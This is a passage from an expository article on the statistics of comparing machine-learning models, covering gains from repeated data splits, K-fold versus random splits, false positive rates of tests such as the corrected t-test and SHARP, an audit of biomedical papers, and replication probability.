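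The real-data figures are rough. WideResNet101's gain of 11.1 has a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7, and Eve and colleagues found that estimates from only fifty repetitions tend to be 3% to 14% too high. A gain larger than the number of splits, such as 5.3 after five, is usually noise, because positively correlated results can't be worth more than independent ones. In one simulation with randomly searched settings, a neural network reached an apparent gain of 31.5 after twenty splits because seven of its 51 worst training runs happened to fall on the first split, which served as the baseline. Averaging the baseline over all twenty splits reduced the gain to 16.1.

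Gains are smaller when labels are very scarce. With five training examples, twenty splits gave the four simulated algorithms gains of only 2.2 to 2.9.

### Why some algorithms gain more

Two splits have correlated evaluation noise mainly because some examples are in both test parts. How much this matters depends on whether the two trained models make the same mistakes on those examples. Let q again be the test fraction, and let r be the correlation between the two models' losses on the shared examples. Then:

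sample gain of K splits ≈ K/(1 + (K − 1)qr)

This is the formula for effective sample size with qr in place of ρ. It leaves out the dependence created by examples used to train one model and test the other.

Ridge regression learns almost the same model from every split of 1,250 examples, so r is close to 1 and the gain can't go much above 1/q, which is 5. The random-features model draws new transformations every time it trains, so it often makes different mistakes on the same example. Its gain of 14.8 after 200 splits corresponds to an r of about 0.3. Averaging over splits cancels much of the error specific to each trained model, so more splits keep helping long after every example has been in a test part.

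Eve and colleagues call the product qr the redundancy, and an analyst can estimate it after three splits without training anything extra:

1. For each of the three pairs of splits, find the examples that both splits tested.
2. Correlate the two models' losses on those examples, combining the three pairs.
3. Multiply the correlation by the test fraction.

With 80/20 splits, the result can't exceed 0.2. A redundancy of 0.19 predicts a gain of 4.3 after twenty splits, and a redundancy of 0.05 predicts 10.3.

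When Eve and colleagues averaged the redundancy over many runs, its rank correlation with the gain after twenty splits was −0.81 over 663 simulated combinations of algorithm and data, and −0.90 over 36 combinations on PatchCamelyon. But an analyst has only one run, and in a preregistered test on 12,150 single runs, the rank correlation was only −0.34. This is partly because 70% of the combinations had a redundancy between 0.15 and 0.20, where the gains differ little.

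A high redundancy reading is a good reason to stop adding splits, while a low one means only that more splits might be worthwhile. Among the third of runs with the highest redundancy, only 2% came from combinations with a gain of 7 or more after twenty splits, and none came from combinations with a gain of 10 or more. Among the third with the lowest redundancy, 34% came from combinations with a gain of 7 or more.

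The statistic needs a separate loss for every example, so it doesn't work for ranking scores. It also needs at least about twenty labeled examples to be reliable. Because it doesn't account for the link between training and testing, it tends to overestimate the gains when the training set is small. With 75 or fewer training examples, actual gains were typically about 20% below the prediction.

### New splits or new seeds

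Researchers who train neural networks often keep one split and retrain with several random seeds. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much different sources contribute to the variance of benchmark scores. The order of the training examples, the starting weights and the hyperparameter search all contributed, but the data split contributed the most. That suggests using the compute to train on new splits instead.

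Eve and colleagues compared the two options directly, with twenty training runs for each, on a simulated regression with 100 training examples:

| Algorithm | Gain from 20 new splits | Gain from 20 seeds on one split |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Randomized decision trees | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Random features | 9.3 | 2.3 |

New seeds can't help ridge regression, because it gives the same model every time. The decision trees are random, but the ensemble probably averages away most of that randomness. For the neural network, five seeds gave a gain of 1.9 and twenty gave only 2.1. Retraining averages out the mistakes that change with the seed, but every retrained model is tested on the same examples, which may include too many difficult ones.

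Extra seeds also average out some of the luck in how good the trained model really is, a benefit that sample gain does not include. But a new split normally comes with a new seed, so it provides the same benefit. Repeating seeds on one split makes sense mainly when a benchmark fixes the test set.

### K-fold or random splits

Analysts can also get more from the same number of training runs by choosing the splits better. O'Connell and Speiser calculate how much variance random splits add because they test some examples more often than others. For K random splits of n examples, with V, T and C as defined earlier, the penalty is approximately:

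((1 − q)V/q + qT/(1 − q) − 2C)/(nK)

K-fold cross-validation gives every example equal weight, so its penalty is zero for any number of folds.

O'Connell and Speiser checked this with a model that predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of nearby training examples, scored by squared error. For 1,000 examples, V is 7.81, T is 1.56 and C is −2.13. The first-order sampling variance, (V + T + 2C)/n, is therefore 0.0051 for both schemes. With ten random 90/10 splits, the penalty is:

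(9 × 7.81 + 1.56/9 + 2 × 2.13)/(1,000 × 10) = 0.0075

The formulas predict a variance of 0.0051 for ten-fold cross-validation and 0.0126 for the random splits. Over 100,000 simulated datasets, the measured variances were 0.0052 and 0.0127. Both schemes used ten training runs on 900 examples each, yet the random splits had about two and a half times the variance. An analyst would need nearly 150 random splits to get within 10% of the variance of ten-fold cross-validation.

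One run of K-fold cross-validation leaves little split noise for further runs to remove. In this example, that noise was 0.2% of the total variance, so nine more runs would be almost pointless.

The remainder was larger with two folds and 250 examples, at 12% of the variance, and also larger for a nearest-neighbor model. In a test with 25 examples, split noise after six runs of five-fold cross-validation was still 2.8% of the sampling variance, which implies about 17% for a single run.

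Ranking scores, which compare examples from two classes, are another exception. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only examples in the same fold, so a ten-fold run covers only a tenth of the possible pairs. With 250 examples, the remaining split noise was 5% of the variance for ten folds and 4% for five, so repetition helps somewhat more for these scores. Paired K-fold divides each class into folds separately and holds out each combination of one fold from each class in turn. It covers every pair once but needs 100 training runs for ten folds.

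For scores that average over individual examples, O'Connell and Speiser find that a fixed number of training runs is usually best used in a single cross-validation with many folds. With fifty runs, for example, one fifty-fold cross-validation would usually be better than ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. This result assumes that larger training sets don't raise the sampling variance, and it requires a further condition on the joint effects of pairs of examples. The differences are small in large datasets because they affect only the part of the variance that shrinks fastest as the dataset grows.

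Eve and colleagues compared repeated five-fold cross-validation with random splits on study sets of 300 PatchCamelyon images:

| Network | Random splits, 5 runs | Five-fold, 5 runs | Random splits, 20 runs | Repeated five-fold, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| WideResNet101 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 8.5 |

Five-fold cross-validation did better than random splits for all three networks after five training runs. After twenty, when the penalty for random splits is smaller, neither scheme was clearly better, and the intervals overlapped widely.

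Keeping the class proportions equal across splits takes no extra compute, but it made little difference for these three networks because the classes in PatchCamelyon are balanced. It mattered more for a fourth network that learned almost nothing and gave nearly the same answer for every image. That network's accuracy depended mostly on how many test images belonged to the class it usually predicted, so keeping the proportions equal halved the variance of a single split.

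### From evaluation noise to the whole variance

The two papers seem to disagree about repeating K-fold cross-validation, but much of the difference comes from the algorithms they study. In O'Connell and Speiser's main example a second run adds almost nothing, while in Eve and colleagues' paper three further runs raised MobileNetV2's gain from 3.9 to 7.1. O'Connell and Speiser's first-order results suit algorithms that learn nearly the same model from slightly different data, and they hold the algorithm's random seed fixed or average over it. A neural network trained on a few hundred images can change considerably from one run to the next, and Eve and colleagues count those changes as noise that averaging can remove.

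They also measure different variances. A test score varies because the test part is small and because the true accuracy of the trained model depends on the training examples. Sample gain accounts for only the first source. The second is hard to reduce by splitting because the training sets overlap heavily.

Suppose a model is about 80% accurate and the test part has 200 examples, so the evaluation noise has a variance of 8 squared percentage points. Suppose also that the true accuracy of the trained models has a variance of 2, has a correlation of 0.8 between splits, and is unrelated to the evaluation noise. Sample gains of 8 after 20 splits and 15 after 200 are similar to those of the random-features model.

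| Splits | Sample gain | Variance from evaluation noise | Variance from training | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 15 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The first nineteen extra splits halve the standard error. The next 180 nearly double the sample gain but reduce the standard error by only 10%, because most of the remaining variance comes from training. The imbalance may be greater in practice. Eve and colleagues report that the covariance between the raw scores of two splits is typically ten to a thousand times the covariance between their evaluation noise. Their simulations probably exaggerate this ratio, because each repetition draws a new regression problem as well as new data.

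Extra splits can help more when estimating the gap between two algorithms than when estimating either score. Suppose that 60% of the variance in each model's loss comes from how difficult an example is for both algorithms, 10% from how well its own algorithm tends to do on that example, and 30% from the particular training run. The losses of two models trained by the same algorithm on different splits then have a correlation of 0.7. Subtracting one algorithm's loss from the other's removes the shared difficulty, so the correlation between splits falls to 0.25 for the differences. With 80/20 splits, the largest possible sample gain is therefore 20 for the gap, compared with about 7 for a score. This suggests that extra splits may help a comparison more than the published gains indicate, at least with algorithms as unstable as these. An analyst can check this by calculating the redundancy from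 the differences in loss, although Eve and colleagues tested the statistic only on single scores.

For a stable algorithm such as ridge regression, one run of five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation provides nearly all the precision that splitting can offer. For neural networks trained on small datasets, twenty training runs can be worthwhile, and they are also more likely to reveal occasional failures like those that reversed the ranking on Yelp. Two hundred runs are hard to justify unless training takes very little compute.

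More splits won't necessarily make a real difference between models statistically significant. At the sample sizes Eve and colleagues studied, adding splits did not make a test within one dataset more likely to detect such a difference.

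## How often each method reports a difference that does not exist

Whether a test reports a difference depends largely on how it counts the splits. To measure how often a test reports a difference that does not exist, researchers have to run it on many comparisons where they know the true gap is zero. Dietterich did this in 1998 without training any models, and Zeng and colleagues did it in 2026 with real data, trained models and thirteen tests.

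### Two copies with equally noisy labels

Zeng and colleagues used four large datasets: handwritten digits, brain scans for predicting age, map data on forest cover, and networks of chemical reactions in cells. They drew up to 100 non-overlapping samples from each dataset, with 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples per sample. They then made two copies of every sample and shuffled the labels of a fixed fraction of the examples, independently in each copy. The two copies therefore have different wrong labels but the same amount of noise.

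The same algorithm was trained on both copies with the same splits, and both models were scored on test examples with the original labels. Any difference between the two models is due to chance, so every significant result is a false positive. The 420 scenarios combined 14 pairings of dataset and sample size with ten noise levels and three ways of choosing the algorithm's settings.

With one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the ordinary t-test and the signed-rank test both falsely reported a difference about 19% of the time. With thirty repetitions, the rate rose to 77%, and it approaches 100% as the number of repetitions grows.

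If the gaps are normal and every pair is equally correlated, a correlation of ρ ≈ 0.13 gives both of the t-test's false positive rates, 19% with ten gaps and 77% with 300. This is only a rough summary of 420 different scenarios. The ten folds of a single run share no test examples, so the correlation between their gaps must come from training.

### How the corrected tests did

With ten folds, the corrected t-test assumes that ρ is 0.1. If the true value is 0.13, the earlier formulas give the test a false positive rate of about 9% with 300 gaps.

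The simulations are consistent with an excess of about that size. Zeng and colleagues counted a scenario as a failure only if the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate lay entirely above 5%. With 100 samples, a failure requires at least ten false positives. A test with a true false positive rate of 5% would fail in about 3% of such scenarios by chance, and one with a true rate of 9% would fail in about 40%. The corrected t-test failed in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten.

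| Test | Scenarios with a rate clearly above 5% | Power | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test, one ten-fold run | 64% | Not comparable | Well below 95% |
| Ordinary t-test, thirty ten-fold runs | 100% | Not comparable | Well below 95% |
| Corrected t-test, five folds | 19% | Slightly below SHARP | 95% on average, but uneven |
| Corrected t-test, ten folds | 44% | Below SHARP with five folds | Not reliably 95% |
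| 5×2 t-test | Very few | 27.8 points below SHARP | Close to 100% |
| SHARP, five folds | Very few | Highest | 96% |

In a second set of simulations with a different design, the corrected t-test controlled its false positive rate, its intervals had stable coverage, and its power was similar to SHARP's. The evidence against the corrected t-test therefore depends on which set of simulations more closely resembles a real comparison.

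The first design probably makes the corrected test report more false differences than it would in an ordinary benchmark. The same labels stay wrong in every split, so a copy with especially damaging errors does worse in almost all of them. The gaps from different splits therefore depend on each other through training, and the correction mostly does not account for this. In an ordinary benchmark, two different algorithms learn from the same labels, so some of the damage may cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

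Zeng and colleagues found that the corrected test produced many false positives when it was given averages instead of individual gaps. Some analysts average the ten folds within each repetition, which gives the test thirty averages instead of 300 gaps. Each average covers the whole dataset, so the averages barely differ from one another, and the test multiplies this tiny spread by a correction meant for single folds.

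### Power and interval coverage

To measure power, Zeng and colleagues added noise to only one of the two copies. They counted a result as a detection only if it favored the model trained on the clean copy. SHARP with five folds had the highest average power of the valid tests, followed by the corrected t-test. Alpaydin's F-test, which uses all ten gaps from the 5×2 design, had more power than Dietterich's t-test but less than SHARP.

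SHARP's lead over the corrected t-test may partly come from the task, which may have given SHARP a larger gap to detect. SHARP trains on fewer examples, and wrong labels probably do more damage when there are fewer correct ones to outweigh them. Its lead over the 5×2 t-test is harder to explain this way, because that test also trains on half the data.

The interval results have a similar limitation. The true gap in each scenario was unknown, so Zeng and colleagues estimated it by averaging the observed gaps over all the samples. This suggests that SHARP's 96% coverage applies to the gap at its smaller training size, so it would not show whether the gap is different at the full size.

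The empirical test of differences is also valid, but it avoids false positives by almost never reporting a difference. It doubles the share of splits won by the less successful model and uses the result as a p-value, so a model must win more than 97.5% of the splits for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With many normally distributed gaps and no true difference, one of the models wins that many 5% of the time if ρ is 0.5, but only about once in 10,000 comparisons if ρ is 0.2. The test had the lowest power of those in the main comparison that allow for dependence.

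### Testing individual predictions

Some researchers apply a test to the individual predictions from cross-validation instead of to each fold's average. On the chemical reaction data, this raised the false positive rate from 24% to 38% for one ten-fold run, and from 81% to 84% for thirty runs.

A single run counts each example only once, so the 38% must come mainly from the influence of training, which the spread between examples largely does not reflect.

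DeLong's test, a common way to compare ranking scores, also uses individual predictions. On the forest data, its false positive rate was 21% for one run and 77% for thirty, compared with 13% and 72% for the t-test on fold averages.

These results are a serious warning about counting test examples after cross-validation, but the design is close to a worst case for that method. The two copies are interchangeable, so neither has an average advantage on any example, and most of the lasting difference between them comes from training. When Wang simulated a test on people in the facial expression study, its false positive rate was only 3%.

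### An audit of published comparisons

Zeng and colleagues also checked how often published research uses the invalid tests. They searched biomedical journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that mentioned cross-validation and some kind of comparison. Of the 210 papers they could assess, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds. Of the other six, four used the corrected t-test, one used the 5×2 t-test, and one used a version of the empirical test.

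The search had started with 2,400 papers:

| Step | Papers removed | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Papers found | | 2,400 |
| Did not compare the performance of models | 525 | 1,875 |
| Did not clearly report a test or confidence interval for the comparison | 1,008 | 867 |
| Had an unclear procedure, or did not use results from folds | 602 | 265 |
| Gave only confidence intervals | 54 | 211 |
| Used a permutation test that was invalid for another reason | 1 | 210 |

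The 97% therefore applies only to papers that tested cross-validation results and explained the test well enough to check, not to all model comparisons. These 204 papers are 11% of the 1,875 that compared models. Some of the excluded papers may have used a separate test set correctly, and others may have made the same mistake without describing it.

A language model screened the papers first, and human readers then checked all 1,197 that it had marked as reporting a test or interval. In a check of fifty papers, the model had wrongly excluded one, so the audit probably missed some eligible papers.

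The audit found no relation between the share of invalid tests and the year, the journal's impact factor, the journal's policies on statistical rigor, or whether researchers shared their code and data. But the sample had only six exceptions, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate effect of any of these. Zeng and colleagues blame a lack of knowledge rather than carelessness, and admit to using invalid tests in their own earlier work.

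They do not conclude that 97% of the papers contain false findings, because a large gap can remain significant under a valid test, and the estimated gap is the same whichever test the researcher uses. We also cannot multiply the 97% by the 19% false positive rate from the simulations. That rate applies only when there is no real difference, and nobody knows how many of the published comparisons have no real difference.

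### Significance that depends on the setup

Researchers can also change a test's result by choosing the number of folds and repetitions. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, using three brain-scan tasks: identifying the sex of 1,000 children, detecting autism in a sample of 600 people, and detecting Alzheimer's disease in a sample of 444.

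In each training run, they fitted a logistic regression and made two altered versions of it, one by adding a random set of numbers to the coefficients and the other by subtracting the same numbers. They used two to fifty folds and one to ten repetitions, and ran each setup 100 times.

On the children's scans, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of significant t-tests by 49 percentage points, averaged over fold counts. Going from two folds to fifty raised it by 7 points, averaged over repetition counts. The corrected t-test gave larger p-values, but it was still most likely to report a difference with many folds and repetitions.

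These significant results are not all false positives in the strict sense, because two versions that are equally good on average over all possible random numbers may still really differ slightly in accuracy for one particular set. The strongest evidence of false positives is the increase of 49 points. Ten repetitions contain little more information than one, so the evidence for a real difference cannot have grown that much.

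Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five ordinary classifiers, using four tests and 25 combinations of folds and repetitions, which gave 100 cases for each pair. On the children's scans, every pair differed significantly in at least one case, but none did in all 100. On the Alzheimer's data, some setups gave significant differences even though the classifiers' average accuracies were within 2 points of one another. A researcher who tries several setups and reports the most favorable one can therefore usually find a significant difference.

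They advise researchers with one dataset to use McNemar's or DeLong's test consistently, because the number of folds had less effect on these tests. But a test can give stable results and still have too many false positives, as DeLong's did on the forest data. The random numbers in the neuroimaging study did not depend on the training examples, so the study could not show the full effect of training on a test that counts individual predictions.

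### Ninety pairs or nine groups

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (November 2026) reports ninety pairs of results, but they come from only nine combinations of dataset and training condition, each with five random seeds and two selection rules. The average scores for the two settings were 0.8136 and 0.8167.

A signed-rank test on the ninety pairs gave p = 0.017, or 0.034 after adjusting for testing two scoring formulas. After averaging within each of the nine combinations, the p-values were 0.625 for one formula and 0.219 for the other. Leaving out a dataset that was not in the original plan left eight combinations and gave p-values of 0.50 and 0.125.

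The grouped result does not show that the settings are equally good. Exact ties left the signed-rank test on eight combinations with only three usable values under the first formula and five under the second, too few for either test to reach significance whatever the true difference. Even eight overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the combinations come from only two datasets. The paper does not claim that its tests had enough power, and it treats the pattern in its scores as descriptive.

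### Real differences that the corrected test misses

A test can also fail to report a difference that exists. Eve and colleagues measured how often the corrected t-test does this. They first used fifty newly drawn datasets and the large benchmarking set to establish which of their three image networks was better at each training size. Fourteen of the fifteen comparisons showed a significant difference. They then ran the corrected t-test separately within each dataset, as someone with only that dataset would.

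For nine of the fourteen differences, the test with twenty splits was not significant in any of the fifty datasets. The highest rate was the 32% mentioned earlier, with 640 training images. The table gives some of the comparisons, with the better network first.

| Comparison | Training images | True gap (points) | Twenty-split average has the right order | Corrected test is significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
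| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 80 | 6.7 | 100% | 6% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 240 | 2.5 | 96% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet101 | 240 | 3.4 | 100% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 | 240 | 0.9 | 82% | 0% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 400 | 3.6 | 100% | 10% |
| DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 640 | 4.0 | 100% | 32% |

The formula explains why the test so rarely reports a difference. With twenty 80/20 splits, the average gap has to exceed about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the single-split gaps, and even with unlimited splits it has to exceed about 0.98 times. Adding splits makes the average and the standard deviation more stable, but their ratio approaches a value that depends on the dataset.

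With 240 training images, each test part has 60 images. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 20% of the images, sampling alone gives a single gap a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. A true gap of 2.5 points is far too small to be significant in a typical dataset, no matter how many splits the analyst runs.

Eve and colleagues describe the test as calibrated but conservative, partly because of its results when they compared each algorithm with itself. They subtracted the algorithm's scores on one set of splits from its scores on another set from the same dataset. The test reported a difference in at most 8% of runs with two splits, and at most 6% with three to ten.

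That check cannot show whether the corrected test allows enough for an accidental advantage of one algorithm over another. A dataset that suits an algorithm raises its scores in both sets of splits, so the effect cancels in the subtraction. The resulting gaps are uncorrelated, so even the ordinary t-test would have roughly the right false positive rate.

The low power is also consistent with the results of Zeng and colleagues, who ranked the corrected test second. They averaged over samples of up to 2,000 examples and over noise levels at which one model learned from completely shuffled labels. Many of the gaps between their models were probably much larger than the gaps between the image networks.

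### What a p-value just under 0.05 is worth

Even a valid test gives weak evidence when it only just reaches significance. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, asks how likely a second study with the same design and new data would be to find a significant difference in the same direction. Bouckaert measured replicability on new splits of the same data, which is an easier standard.

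In one of Berrar's examples, classifier A beats classifier B on 29 of 44 datasets. If each were equally likely to win, a result at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.0488. A would also need at least 29 wins in a second study for the result to be significant. If A's true chance of winning on a dataset is 29/44, it has a 57% chance of winning that many.

That estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for A's chance of winning runs from 50.1% to 79.5%, so the probability of replication could be from about 2.5% to 99%. The estimate may also be too high for published results. If researchers publish mainly significant differences, the published gaps and any probabilities calculated from them are too large on average.

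For p = 0.01, Berrar puts the probability of replication at about 75%. To reach about 95%, Berrar recommends lowering the significance threshold to 0.003 or less. A simpler calculation, which assumes that the test statistic varies as much when there is a real difference as when there is none, gives only about 84% for p = 0.003 and reaches 95% at about p = 0.0003.

Berrar's formula for cross-validation starts from the corrected t-test because the ordinary t-test is unsuitable. A p-value of 0.04 from an ordinary t-test on many repeated splits is even weaker evidence than the same p-value from the corrected test.

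### Weighing the two errors

A significant result is informative only if the test is much more likely to give one when there is a real difference than when there is none. Suppose half of all comparisons involve a real difference. We can then calculate how many of the significant results are real:

| Test | False positive rate | Power | Significant results that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test, thirty ten-fold runs | 77% | 100%, the best possible | 56% |
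| Ordinary t-test, one ten-fold run | 19% | 100%, the best possible | 84% |
| Valid test with low power | 5% | 6% | 55% |
| Valid test with moderate power | 5% | 32% | 86% |
| Valid test with high power | 5% | 80% | 94% |

After thirty repetitions, a significant result from the ordinary test barely raises the probability of a real difference above the 50% we started with, even if the test never misses a real difference. A significant result from a valid test with 6% power raises it no more. The corrected test may do somewhat better than the third row suggests, because its false positive rate on the image networks may have been below 5%. With twenty splits, it gave no significant results in the one comparison without a clear difference.

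A missed difference is also easier to recover from than a false positive. A researcher who gets no significant result can still report the average gap with a wide interval, and that gap put the better image network first in most of the datasets. A reader who sees only a false claim of significance has nothing to correct it with. The false positive is therefore the more serious error in a published claim that one algorithm is better. Someone choosing privately between two algorithms that cost the same to run needs only the average gap.

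Existing experiments do not settle which valid test is best. Zeng and colleagues compared many tests, but with one algorithm trained on two sets of noisy labels. Eve and colleagues compared real networks whose true scores they knew almost exactly, but they tried only the corrected t-test and had fifty datasets for each comparison. With fifty datasets, an estimate of a 5% false positive rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Estimating it to within 1 point with 95% confidence would take about 1,800.

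A better experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could take pairs of different algorithms and adjust the settings of one until both had the same true score at a chosen training size. They could then draw thousands of small datasets and run every test on each. To compare the tests' power, they could adjust the tests to have the same actual false positive rate and run them on pairs with small, known differences. Some pairs should be slight modifications of one algorithm, since the theory is least reassuring for such pairs.

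SHARP would have to identify the algorithm that is better at the full training size, not just at half that size. If the corrected t-test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% in such an experiment, analysts would have little reason to give up half their training data. If the rate were often 10% or more, SHARP would be the better choice for datasets large enough that halving them rarely changes which algorithm is better.
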